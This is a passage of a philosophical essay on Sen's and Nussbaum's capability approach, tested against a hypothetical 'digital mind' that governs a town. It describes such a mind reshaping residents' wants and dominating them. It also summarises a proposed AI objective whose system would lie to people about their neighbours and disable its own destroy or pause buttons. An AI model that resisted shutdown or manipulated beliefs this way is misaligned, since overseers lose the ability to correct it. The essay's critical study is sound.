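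Later refinements address the crisps example. In a 2000 paper, Pattanaik and Xu grouped similar options together and in effect counted the groups. The economist Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert had suggested in 1993 that the range of options should matter too. If a person can travel one mile or ten, being able to travel five adds nothing to her range. Both ideas still avoid preferences, but someone has to decide which options are similar or how to measure their range. Similar options also sometimes matter a great deal. Ostapiuk retells Sen's example of a guest who would like an apple but is too polite to take the last one. Two apples are about as similar as options can be, but she can eat one only if there is a second.

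At the other extreme is a rule that the economist David Kreps analysed in 1979, on which a set of options is exactly as good as the best option in it. The rule measures how useful freedom is for getting what one wants. It ranks a choice of three careers above a choice of three diseases, as it should. But if a woman would rather stay in than go out, locking her front door does not lower her score, which is the result that Pettit found absurd. A digital mind could therefore lock the door without lowering her score by first giving her a preference for staying in.

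In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu took a middle approach, judging a set of options by a collection of preference rankings. An option might add to a person's freedom, for example, if at least one ranking in the collection puts it above everything else she has. Changing the woman's own preference then makes no difference, because the collection stays the same. But somebody has to choose the collection. If it contains every possible ranking, each disease will come first in at least one of them, and the rule will again just count options. If it contains only the rankings that a reasonable person could have, somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Ryan adds that such approaches often run into impossibility results, because combining several rankings into one resembles combining several people's votes.

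### What people have reason to value

Sen says the capabilities that matter are those people "have reason to value". The phrase excludes the choice between three diseases, but it also makes the measure of freedom depend on valuation again. Ostapiuk takes three readings of it from the philosophers Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko. On the *procedural autonomy* reading, each person decides what she values. On the *process* reading, people have reason to value what they would value after reflection or public discussion. On the *perfectionist* reading, they have reason to value whatever is objectively valuable.

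The choice between these readings matters if a digital mind has removed a resident's wish to attend public meetings. If she decides for herself what is valuable, closing the meeting hall no longer takes away anything she has reason to value. If meetings are objectively valuable, she has lost something whatever she thinks, but then somebody has to know what is objectively valuable. The process reading offers some protection, as long as the mind has not removed the wish from everybody. A visitor from a town that still holds meetings might persuade her that she is missing something, just as the women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water once they knew that others had it. If every participant in the discussion has lost the same wish, they may simply agree that meetings are not valuable.

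According to Ostapiuk, Sen insists on procedural autonomy. Sen points out that he has never proposed an objective list, and that nobody has to use a capability she does not want. The economist Robert Sugden still fears that experts or officials will end up deciding which desires are rational, and Sen does write of "valuable functionings", which exclude being murdered. The paper *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* describes this as a dilemma between relativism and elitism, and argues that Sen treats at least personal autonomy as an objective value. If that is right, Sen has grounds to object to a mind that shapes people's wants even when nobody in the town complains.

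Sen's theory also relies on preferences when a person cannot choose. He holds that a doctor respects an unconscious patient's liberty by giving her the treatment she would have wanted, even if a different one would improve her chances. Since the patient chooses nothing, her liberty here consists in what happens to her matching her preferences. This seems right in a hospital, but a digital mind could also claim to respect people's liberty when it makes all sorts of decisions for them, including decisions that follow preferences it gave them.

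The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen relied too heavily on the idea of freedom. As Olsaretti (2005) reports the objection, Sen either defines freedom too broadly or has an implausibly "athletic" view of well-being, on which people do well only by exercising their abilities. A baby, for example, benefits from being fed without choosing anything. Olsaretti defends a central role for freedom by appealing to endorsement, meaning a person's own acceptance of the things that make her life good. She argues that the best way to promote endorsement is to give people the effective freedom to attain valuable things and the freedom to forgo them. For example, a nun is more likely to embrace convent life if she could have left.

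This gives a society a reason to keep options open even when they are bad for the people who take them. Whether that reason still applies to a digital mind depends on what endorsement is. If endorsement is just a feeling of approval, the mind may be able to produce the feeling directly, and then it no longer needs to keep other options open. If endorsement counts only when the person could have refused and nobody engineered her acceptance, then freedom is part of endorsement, and the mind cannot produce endorsement without it. The second view is safer, but to apply it we would have to know how a person came to accept her life, and we could not settle that from her testimony alone.

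### A measure based on possible goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), the AI researchers Heitzig and Potham propose a measure of freedom that a machine could calculate. They take from Sen the idea of judging people's situation by what they are able to attain, and design an AI system whose objective is to increase that ability. The system has a model of how the world works and a model of how a person would behave if she had any one of many possible goals. It is not given information about what anyone actually wants, and it does not try to infer it.

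From these the system calculates, for each possible goal *g*, how likely she would be to attain it. The result, *C_g*, is 1 if she has attained the goal already. Otherwise it is the value the system expects *C_g* to have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that she is sure to attain in three steps has a *C_g* of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Her power is then

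*I = log₂ ( the sum of C_g^ζ over all her possible goals ),*

where the exponent *ζ* is greater than 1. The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a choice between two certain outcomes. If the exponent is 2 and we ignore discounting, the formula gives these results:

| What she can attain | Sum of squared chances | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, for certain | 4 | 2 |
| Either of two goals, for certain | 2 | 1 |
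| One goal, for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Any of four goals, with a 50% chance | 1 | 0 |
| Any of four goals, with a 25% chance | 0.25 | −2 |

Raising the exponent above 1 gives more weight to reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this with a choice between two coin tosses. A similar choice is between two buses, each of which will go to one of two towns depending on a toss. A passenger can aim for any of the four towns with a 50 per cent chance of getting there. This choice is worth as much as two buses with fixed destinations if the exponent is 1, but only as much as one if the exponent is 2.

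The last row of the table gives one argument for an exponent of exactly 2. If someone has a 25 per cent chance of each outcome whatever she does, luck alone decides what happens to her, so it seems fitting that her score should be as far below zero as the score of a person in full control is above it. Only an exponent of 2 produces this result. The logarithm allows the scores for separate parts of life to be added together. Four options at work (2 bits) and eight at home (3 bits) make 32 combinations (5 bits).

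To see how this protects people from having their wants changed, suppose a resident has three possible goals and the exponent is 2. If she wanted to, she would have a 0.9 chance of going swimming and a 0.8 chance of holding a public meeting, and she could certainly stay at home. Her power is log₂(0.9² + 0.8² + 1²), or about 1.29 bits.

Suppose that she wants to swim, and a digital mind persuades her to want to stay at home instead. Her chance of getting what she wants rises from 0.9 to 1, so this would be progress for a system that aimed to satisfy her. Her power is still 1.29 bits, because the formula sums over all three goals, whichever one she holds. If the mind drains the pool, her power drops to log₂(0.64 + 1), or 0.71 bits, even if she no longer wants to swim. Changing her goal to one that is easier to satisfy therefore does not help a system with this objective.

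The system could also change what people want without lowering their scores. If its owner also wanted it to sell armchairs, it could persuade the whole town to want to stay at home. A person's score falls only if the persuasion affects what she would do about her other goals. Someone who has become so passive that she would not organise a meeting even if she wanted one is less likely to hold one, so her score falls. In Nussbaum's terms, she has lost an internal capability.

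*I* has the same problem as earlier measures that count options. When a person can attain every goal with certainty, *I* is the logarithm of the number of goals, so it ranks people's situations in the same order as the counting rule in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Heitzig and Potham take it as an axiom that a person's power depends only on how likely she is to attain her goals, not on what the goals are. Being able to get any of four diseases with certainty therefore counts as 2 bits, the same as being able to enter any of four careers with certainty.

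The score also depends on how we describe the goals. If we replace "go swimming" in the example with three goals, each for a different stroke and each with a 0.9 chance, the resident's power rises from 1.29 to 2.03 bits, though nothing at the pool has changed. Heitzig and Potham admit that the set of goals is open to this kind of distortion and to deliberate manipulation. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The score would then depend on how finely the system's model divides up the world, which they list among the choices that could lead to wishful thinking.

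Other researchers had already proposed AI systems that increase people's "empowerment", a measure from information theory that dates from 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and what happens next, which is roughly how much her choice of action can determine the outcome. Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, it doesn't depend on her preferences, and it gives 2 bits when she can choose with certainty among four outcomes. For the two unpredictable buses, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives 0 bits, but empowerment gives 1 because her choice settles which pair of towns she might end up in. The larger difference is that channel capacity assumes she will use her options perfectly.

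### How such a system would behave

Many of the behaviours that Heitzig and Potham derive come from accounting for people's imperfect use of their options. For instance, their system would not offer people as many options as possible. Suppose a customer is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other item. With an exponent of 2, a menu of two items gives her 0.63 bits and a menu of six gives her 1.09, but a menu of twenty gives her only 0.65 because she so often picks the wrong item. This sensibly departs from strict monotonicity, under which every added item would make her freer.

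The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent. If the system obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she meant to ask for is 0.891. If it asks "are you sure?" once, and starts again whenever she does not confirm, her chance rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the best policy is to ask once. The system would still obey eventually, since a person who never gets what she orders has no power to attain it.

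Heitzig and Potham also show that, in a simple case with one perfectly rational person, the system would do best to commit in advance to how it will behave, because she can plan better when she knows what it will do. They expect it to follow most social norms for a similar reason. It would give people the means to harm themselves only if it estimated that they would probably not do so, and would be even less likely to give them the means to harm others.

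Some of the other behaviours are alarming, because the objective can reward the system for changing what people believe, even though it gives no reward for changing what they want. Suppose a flood defence will work only if everyone helps to build it, and each resident will help only if she expects the others to. If the residents are undecided, the system might tell each of them that her neighbours have already agreed. The lie would increase everyone's chance of attaining their goals, so the objective favours it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might manipulate people's beliefs about each other in this way, and suggest penalising it for letting those beliefs drift away from its own predictions.

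The system would also tend to resist being destroyed. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. People have more power while the system is running, because it helps them. Pausing it removes this help temporarily and destroying it removes the help permanently, so in most cases the system disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It may disable the pause button too if people would press it often or depend heavily on the system's help. In a numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system running and 90 without it. Assuming she might well destroy the system if she could, it leaves the pause button enabled only if her chance of pressing it at each opportunity is below about one in eleven.

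The more people come to rely on the system, the stronger its reason to stop them from switching it off, which is a serious defect in anything meant to protect human freedom. Heitzig and Potham say it is not clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power according to the measure. But that assumes the measure captures everything important about power, and they say it almost certainly misses something. The ability to get rid of the system could well be one of the things it misses. To reduce dependence on the system, they suggest making it plan for the possibility that it will break down or become corrupted.

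All of these results are theoretical. The proofs concern small invented situations, usually with one person and a few possible actions, and assume an adequate model of the world and of human behaviour. The claims about norms, self-harm and manipulated beliefs are hypotheses without formal analysis. Heitzig and Potham have not tested any of this on real people, and they call for others to look for ways the approach could fail.

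### Trivial and harmful freedoms

Even if freedom in general could be measured perfectly, it might not be what a society should aim at. In 2003 Nussbaum criticised Sen for writing, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), as though freedom were a single good and the various capabilities were instances of it. She doubts that promoting freedom is a coherent project. If rich people are free to make large donations to political campaigns, everyone else's vote counts for less. Landowners' freedom to keep their land may prevent reforms that would free the poor. Any freedom requires a constraint, since a person is free to do something only if others may not stop her.

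Heitzig and Potham's formula partly answers the charge of incoherence. It can compare what the donors gain with what the voters lose, and a husband's freedom to beat his wife would count against the total because it would reduce hers. But the formula cannot rank the freedoms themselves. Suppose, for example, that a woman is certain of being able to achieve any of four goals, one of which is voting. If she loses the vote but gains the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet and to choose the colour of her bins, she has five goals, and her power rises from 2 bits to 2.32.

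Nussbaum argues that asking people how much they value each freedom would not help. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid to use it. She holds that justice still requires the vote, and that losing it is a different kind of loss from losing the freedom to ride without a helmet. The amount someone would pay is an expressed preference, so her argument also applies where a digital mind has persuaded people that their votes are worth nothing.

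At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied to Nussbaum that freedom is always good in itself but that people can use it badly, as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because some freedoms involve an injustice by definition, so it makes little sense to call them good in themselves and bad only in use. Her examples are a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment and an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

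Sen could perhaps describe the same freedoms more generally, and say that an employer's freedom to choose his staff is good but that he misuses it when he discriminates. But then the answer depends on how the freedoms are described, as it did with the three swimming strokes, and somebody has to decide which freedoms to protect and what to call them. Nussbaum reaches a similar conclusion. If a constitution said only that all citizens are entitled to freedom, nobody could tell whether the society was just.

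London and Heidari (2024) take the same side for AI in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They use the capability approach, with a set of fundamental capabilities, to model what it means for an AI system to benefit or assist people and what moral failures can occur in the attempt. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a machine with a deep understanding of what the capabilities mean, and that the list is difficult to compile. The list is indeed difficult to compile, but the objection about understanding is weaker than it looks, because Heitzig and Potham's own example of a model of human behaviour includes social norms, which they say systems based on language models already understand.

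In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) apply Nussbaum's ten central capabilities to AI tools in medicine. They argue that expanding a capability is not always an improvement, since being able to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing. They consider an AI tool ethically controversial if it damages a central capability, and determining whether it does requires looking at conversion factors. A bicycle that greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands may be useless in a desert, and a medical tool that is useful in one hospital may likewise be useless in another.

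They also point out that technology can change what people think a capability involves. Social media, for example, have influenced how people think about personal relationships, and therefore what they understand by affiliation. A digital mind could go much further by leaving affiliation on the list but persuading people that talking to it is all that affiliation requires. If the residents of the town then checked the list, they would conclude that everyone was above the threshold.

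## Can a list be satisfied while people remain unfree?

Suppose the ten-activity town adopts Nussbaum's list and its digital mind obeys it. The hall where residents hold public meetings stays open, anyone may speak, and residents decide by vote how to run the town and what the mind may do. Then the mind removes everyone's wish to attend. A capability list guarantees options, but people use an option only if they want to, so the mind can follow the list exactly and still govern the town alone.

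A student in a 2007 course at Pomona College raised much the same objection, according to the course notes. Nussbaum distrusts satisfaction because people's desires adapt to bad conditions, yet she lets people act on those same desires when they choose whether to use their capabilities. Adaptation could therefore be a problem for her theory at that point, as it is for the theories she rejects.

Residents could also keep the right to take part in politics but lose their say in other ways. They might forget how to argue a case. The town might define participation so loosely that a suggestion box is enough. Or the hall might stay open only as long as the mind permits. The capability approach deals fairly well with the loss of skill. It is weakest when people lose the wish to take part, or when a provider is so powerful that nobody can make it keep its promises.

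### Removing the wish to attend

Nussbaum thinks that unused freedoms have value, as the right to vote does for the Amish. But in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she also concedes that capabilities would be pointless if people slept through life and never used them. She points out that investigators can hardly avoid inferring a capability from its use. She takes high political participation in Gujarat as a sign that people there are able to participate, though someone might be able to vote and choose not to. An inspector should therefore be suspicious when nobody uses a capability, but the mind can truthfully reply that people are free to use it and don't want to.

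The list contains a better answer: practical reason, the capability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Nussbaum gives it an organising role because planning a life means choosing and ordering all the other functionings, and she holds that good policy on any capability respects a person's practical reason. So a mind that bypasses a resident's judgement to change her wishes about meetings also provides political participation in a defective form.

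Whether this rules out preference-shaping depends on how the mind does it. Take a resident called Ines, who has attended meetings for years.

- The mind alters her brain overnight. She wakes with no wish to attend, and nothing else about her is different.
- The mind shows her accurate figures. She has spent 300 hours at meetings and her vote has never changed a result. She thinks about this and stops going.
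- The mind puts on a concert she would love every time there is a meeting. She always picks the concert, and after a few years she no longer thinks about meetings.

The wording of the item does not quite cover the overnight change, even though that change looks like the clearest violation. The mind has removed one product of Ines's practical reason, but the next morning she can still form a conception of the good and reflect on it critically. To condemn the change, we have to read the item as requiring that Ines use this ability to form her conception of the good, not just have the ability. Nussbaum would probably accept this reading. She says that rape can be said to violate a woman's dignity because it invades her inner life and changes her relationship to herself, so she clearly does not think that harm consists only in closing off options.

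But nobody forms a conception of the good alone. Ines got her interest in meetings from someone, perhaps a talkative aunt. On the demanding reading, we need to know which influences work through a person's judgement and which bypass it, and we can't learn this from the list.

One possible test, which the Pomona notes take from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, is whether people's support depends on false beliefs. If people support a monarchy because they believe that kings are born with superior intellects, learning the facts will undermine their support, so something was wrong with it. This test identifies a problem when a mind lies, but not in the overnight change or the concerts, where Ines believes nothing false.

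Nussbaum judges a change in preferences by its direction. An Indian women's organisation made videos to show women that they had more options, and she approves of the result. But she says we would not call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. On her account, a habitual preference counts if it is for having an item on the list, but not if it is against having it. This does not help Ines, who never wants to attend meetings but has nothing against the right to attend them and might even vote to keep the hall open.

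Under a more promising test, an influence is legitimate if it would have failed had the reasons behind it been bad, and if it would survive Ines finding out about it. The overnight change fails because it would have worked on her whatever the merits of meetings. The figures pass because she could have looked at them and decided that meetings were worth attending anyway. The concerts probably fail because their influence would not survive her learning why they always fall on the same night. However, a very capable mind could pass this test and still steer people wherever it liked by choosing which true and relevant facts to mention. The test would therefore also need a limit on the total amount of influence, like the one Kanwal and Tran proposed. Practical reason gives us grounds to object to preference-shaping, but we can't use it to tell which influences are objectionable without a separate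 account of legitimate influence.

### What people are owed, and whether to trust what they want

Calling the residents' indifference an adaptive preference does not settle whether to ignore it, because the term has two senses, which people often confuse. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the philosopher Jessica Begon calls a preference *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to a person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally, and *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what she and others are entitled to. Her examples show that a preference can be either, both or neither.

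| Preference | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to what people are owed? |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim has grown attached to her captor and does not want to leave | Yes | Yes |
| The fox decides that he does not want the grapes | Yes | No |
| A widow accepts hunger so that her children can eat | No | Yes |
| Someone wants to be well fed and free | No | No |

The widow may have thought carefully and done the best she could for the people she loves, so we need not call her confused. Her acceptance of hunger is still no reason to give her, or any other widow, less food. Similarly, the residents are owed a hall even if staying at home is a sensible response to a town that runs itself.

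The distinction also helps with the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's objection that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss the views of disabled people who value their lives as they are. Begon replies that a deaf person can have every central capability in a society that accommodates deafness, so capability theorists have no reason to discount her preference for her own life. They should discount only views such as the belief that nobody needs the opportunity for meaningful work, when held by someone who never had that opportunity, and they can do so without calling that person irrational.

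Begon identifies justice-adaptive preferences by asking whether a person formed the preference without having the relevant central capability up to the threshold. Nussbaum's test may be circular, because people with reliable preferences help to justify the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on it. Begon's test avoids this circularity by requiring people to have had a capability before they reject it, whether or not they value it.

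The hall has always been open, so the residents have had the capability to attend meetings, and Begon's test gives no reason to discount their indifference. It would give one if the mind had locked the hall and the residents had then lost interest. This is a serious gap, because preferences that pass the test count as evidence about what belongs on the list. Residents who have always been able to attend meetings could report that a good life does not require doing so, and political participation might come off the list even though everyone acted in good faith.

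We could close the gap by treating practical reason as one of the capabilities a person must have when she forms a preference. Ines's indifference would then be justice adaptive if the mind had produced it by overriding her practical reason. This follows only on the demanding reading of practical reason, so it again depends on an account of legitimate influence.

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) distinguishes two kinds of respect. We show people *primary recognition respect* by letting them live by their own convictions, and *secondary recognition respect* by recognising those convictions as valuable even when they conflict with a capability list. A list that discounts what people want can offer the first while denying the second. Some residents may have decided that meetings were a waste of time long before any digital mind arrived, and from the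 outside they look exactly like Ines. Dismissing all indifference to politics would insult them, so we need to know where each person's indifference came from. Terlazzo complains that Nussbaum never gives a principled account of which preferences are adaptive, and the town would need one to distinguish these residents from Ines.

### Losing the skill

People who never attend meetings eventually forget how to take part in them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes how a similar loss of skill could happen in medicine. In its imagined case, junior radiologists train on scans that an AI system has already marked, so they learn to notice what it marks. Their senior colleagues get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the system misses. The system then learns from the doctors' agreement with it. The paper also cites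 earlier work on pilots, whose flying skills can deteriorate when they rely heavily on the autopilot.

The capability approach is clear here, because a combined capability includes an internal one. Residents who can no longer think critically about a proposal or speak in public have lost the capability for political participation, so the mind would be violating the list.

The breach may take a long time to show up on the list, though. Suppose that 1,000 residents can all argue a case in public when the mind removes their wish to attend meetings, and that each year a tenth of those who still have this skill lose it. About 350 people have it after ten years, and about 120 after twenty. Children who have never seen a meeting don't learn it. The removal of the wish does eventually show up as a breach, but only when few people are still able to complain in public.

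Schools can teach children to debate. Adults mostly keep a skill by using it, but requiring them to attend meetings would mean enforcing a functioning, which Nussbaum generally opposes. A milder remedy is for the mind to leave some decisions to the residents. If it refuses to schedule rubbish collection, they will have to meet to arrange it or put up with uncollected rubbish. This also changes what people want, but it does so by letting them live with the results of their own decisions.

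The mind might instead offer to supply the missing judgement itself. Nussbaum allows something similar for people with severe cognitive disabilities. A surrogate may exercise some capabilities for them, for example by voting on their behalf, and may supply part of the internal capability, but only if they cannot develop enough of the ability on their own. The residents could have developed it, so the mind would be justifying its role as surrogate by a lack of judgement that its own neglect caused.

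### Defining participation too thinly

The tenth item on the list includes being able to participate "effectively" in the political choices that govern one's life, which at least rules out token consultation. But Nussbaum leaves each country to set the threshold, and warns that a country could set it low enough to meet easily but below what human dignity requires.

The problem with a more generous arrangement is harder to identify. Suppose residents vote on 100 questions a year, and the mind carries out each result whenever it agrees. It agrees 95 times, either because it has good judgement or because it has quietly influenced opinion. The residents get what they voted for 95 per cent of the time, more often than most electorates do.

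In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) defends a test that this arrangement fails. He argues that freedom requires *decisive preference*, which means that a person must get what she prefers because she prefers it, and would have got the alternative if she had preferred that. The residents got what they voted for on all 95 questions, but they didn't control the outcomes, because the mind would have done the same thing if they had voted the other way on any of them.

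Begon's version of the capability approach leads to a similar result. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon understands capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain domains of life, whereas Nussbaum understands them as opportunities to perform valuable functionings. Voting is a functioning, and the residents can do it as often as they like, but they lack control over the town.

A thick definition can also weaken without anyone amending it. Begon holds that what it means to possess a capability depends partly on what people can reasonably expect at the time, which is sensible for health care but awkward if a digital mind has influenced those expectations. Trivedi and colleagues say that an arrangement loses legitimacy when it bypasses the channels for participation or makes them ineffective, and that people then resist it, get around it or withdraw. But residents who like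 95 decisions out of 100 have little reason to investigate, so they may not notice that this has happened.

### Depending on favour

Now suppose none of this has happened. The residents want to attend, they argue well, and the mind carries out every vote, including the ones it dislikes. But it could stop tomorrow, and nobody could make it start again.

Pettit does not think people in this position are free. He models his reasoning on the case against the idea that a person can become free by giving up a desire. His argument goes roughly as follows.

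1. Suppose that you are free as long as you get whatever you prefer, even if you get it only because someone powerful is well disposed towards you.
2. You annoy your master, and he interferes with you constantly. You are not free.
3. You learn to like him, or at least to flatter him and hide what you are up to. He relents, and you now get what you prefer.
4. By the standard in step 1, you have made yourself free by ingratiating yourself.
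5. Nobody becomes free that way, so the standard is wrong. Freedom requires that your preference be decisive whether or not the powerful favour you.

The argument about flattery is less conclusive than the one about the locked door. Someone who talks herself out of wanting to go through the door leaves it locked, but someone who successfully flatters her master changes her situation, because he stops interfering. One could say that she has become freer by humiliating herself. Sen's notion of a capability set accounts for part of that humiliation, since her set includes attending the meeting while flattering her master but excludes attending it while telling him what she thinks of him. If the mind expected flattery from the residents, their capability sets would be smaller for the same reason.

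The harder case is therefore a provider that asks for nothing, and Pettit describes one. An oil-rich ruler spends his enormous income on his poor subjects, perhaps on a whim. He sets up generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises helicopters for public use, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals in the world. People may use all this or ignore it. Pettit says that they have good prospects of functioning well but lack the capabilities, because the ruler is in no way bound to continue. In a second version, they can make the benefits more secure by fawning on him, his family and his favourites, which Pettit expects most people to find repellent.

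Pettit calls such a position *domination*, which means being subject to someone who has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, even if he never uses it. On this view, a benevolent digital mind dominates the town however well it has behaved. Pettit also argues that a society could not solve this by guaranteeing people's functionings and removing their choice over whether to have them, because any power that can stop people from opting out can presumably stop them from opting in, and they would have to keep its favor.

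Some philosophers are less troubled by the ruler. Pettit reads G. A. Cohen as holding that what matters is having access to good things, regardless of how a person gets it or whether it depends on someone's whim. Pettit suspects that Cohen had overlooked cases like the ruler's.

Pettit presented this as a defence of Sen, though he admitted that Sen had never explicitly said that freedom must be independent of favour. In *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, Sen (2001) thanked Pettit and two other commentators for partly defending and partly challenging him. He answered Pettit in *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009) by comparing three situations of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first, she gets no help and stays in. In the second, a social security scheme or well-meaning volunteers always help her, so she goes out whenever she wants. In the third, she has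 well-paid servants who must obey her.

The woman with volunteers and the woman with servants have much the same capability, and both have far more than the woman who cannot go out. As Sen understands Pettit's conception of freedom, only the woman with servants is free. Sen objects that this misses the difference between being able to leave the house and being stuck in it. He thinks freedom has more than one aspect, so non-domination can supplement capability but should not replace it.

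He is surely right that an open hall is better than a locked one, whoever holds the key. But the example treats a social security scheme and volunteers as alike, and Pettit could distinguish them. If the woman has a legal right to help that a court will enforce, she does not depend on anyone's kindness, though she may still depend on the state. De Wispelaere and Casassas, in *A Life of One's Own*, apply the republican view to disability and consider domination by the state as well as by individuals.

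Nussbaum's list is closer to Pettit's position than Sen's framework is. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* argues that the two views converge once a list includes self-respect and dignity, as Nussbaum's does. Nussbaum also says that nearly everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit slavery, even if a majority favoured it and the slaves had signed a contract. The prohibition would presumably apply to generous owners too.

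### Security when the provider is stronger

The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit add a requirement that is easier to put into practice than non-domination. Nussbaum reports that they argue in *Disadvantage* that people must be able to count on having a capability in the future. In their work with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, they found that this security was overwhelmingly important to the immigrants' ability to use and enjoy the capabilities on the list. Nussbaum applies the idea to Vasanti. When Vasanti lived on a loan from her brothers, she had opportunities for health and work, but they could have called in the loan or turned her out of the house at any time. A loan from a women's organisation gave her security because she could keep up the payments as long as she worked regularly.

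Nussbaum insists that security is objective, so a government cannot provide it by bewitching people into feeling secure. This rules out the most obvious way for a digital mind to satisfy the list without protecting people. But an objective measure might still favour the mind over a democracy. Suppose the mind has a 0.1 per cent chance of closing the hall in any year, while an ordinary young democracy has a 2 per cent chance of a coup. Over fifty years, the hall has a 95 per cent chance of staying open under the mind, and the democracy has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding a coup. Anyone who cares only about reliable access should choose the mind.

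These figures leave out what happens when people displease their provider. Vasanti's brothers may have been very unlikely to call in their loan, but she would still have hesitated to quarrel with them. For the town, the important number is the chance that the hall stays open after residents vote to restrict or replace the mind. That chance could be low even if the hall is almost certain to stay open in an ordinary year, because in an ordinary year nobody tries to do either. Pettit would want more than a high chance, since the mind would still decide whether the hall stays open. But residents have reason to worry about this number, and they can't learn it from a clean record.

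Countries usually make capabilities secure with a constitution that is hard to amend. Nussbaum points out that a constitution does not enforce itself and adds to security only if people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges. The courts also need the backing of some power that the government cannot ignore. Pettit describes three ways citizens constrain a government without making every decision themselves, and each is weaker against a digital mind.

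*Reaction* works when a government fears what people will do if it ignores them. A digital mind that runs the power supply and food deliveries may have little to fear from a strike. *Representation* works through activists who share people's interests and press them on the government. The mind could persuade the activists, or remove their wish to be activists. *Regulation* works by exposing the people who govern to the effects of their own laws. Ministers who let the public water supply become polluted have to drink it too, but a digital mind would not.

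Admittedly, nobody is completely secure against a stronger power. An army or a determined majority could take away the vote in any democracy. But soldiers and voters have to coordinate, and some of them will refuse, whereas a single mind needs nobody's cooperation. Pettit allows that independence of favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will. The town could make it harder by dividing control among several minds that answer to different people, though it would then depend on their not colluding. It could keep its own food, power and records so that it would survive a quarrel. It could also insist on an off switch, though Heitzig and Potham's system would often disable one because people benefit from the system's help.

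Pettit counts interference as arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to respect the interests that people are ready to avow. A mind forced to respect those interests would have to do what the residents say is in their interests. But if it could also change what they say, it could comply perfectly and still keep control of the town.

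## Who should decide what is on the list?

The ten-activity town took its list from Nussbaum, and nobody asked the residents. They might reasonably want a say in what a digital mind owes them. But if they draw up the list themselves, the mind could influence what they include. It could persuade them to leave out the promise to keep the hall open, and then close the hall without breaking any promise.

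Sen and Nussbaum disagree about how much of a capability list philosophical argument can settle and how much must be left to public discussion. Neither was considering digital minds, but a persuasive digital mind would make their disagreement much more urgent.

### Sen's case against a fixed list

Sen does not object to making lists for particular purposes. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help develop what became the Human Development Index, and they used a very short list because the index had to be calculated from available statistics. But Sen opposes a single, final list for every purpose, which he compared to a mausoleum in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004). He explained his reasons more fully in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005).

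- Purposes differ. Someone who measures poverty and someone who drafts a bill of rights need different lists. Leaving a capability off an all-purpose list gives it a weight of zero in every exercise, whatever the exercise is about.
- Conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it could sensibly concentrate on elementary education and basic health without worrying whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since the arrival of the internet, Sen thinks, access to it matters to all Indians.
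- People learn from argument. Feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had recognised dimly or not at all.

Even a complete list would leave open how much each item counts. Sen rejects any fixed order of priority, because if nourishment always ranked above shelter, the smallest improvement in people's diet would outweigh housing all of them. Food should probably come first in a famine, and shelter when people are well fed but sleeping outdoors.

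Sen would leave the choice of capabilities to public reasoning. A claim that a capability matters must be able to survive "unobstructed discussion" among people with plenty of information. This test is more demanding than a vote. If a government jails anyone who mentions a right, its citizens' silence isn't evidence against that right, because they haven't had the discussion. The discussion should also include views from other countries. Sen follows Adam Smith in wanting people to examine their own customs from a distance, as others would see them, and he applies this both to the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and to capital punishment in the United States.

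Sen also gives a reason to care who makes the list even if everybody would have made the same one. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when some officious guardians of society order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated what Sen calls the process aspect of her freedom. He says that capabilities cannot deal adequately with this aspect, because they describe a person's opportunities and give too little information about the fairness of the processes around her. By the same reasoning, residents would still have a complaint if a digital mind worked out which ten capabilities they would choose and imposed exactly those.

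### Nussbaum's reply

Suppose a country decides, after much discussion, that girls don't need an education. Nussbaum says that if we accept that decision as final, we have given in to the kind of subjective preferences Sen has spent his career opposing. A council of Vasanti's neighbours might likewise have left protection from violent husbands off its list.

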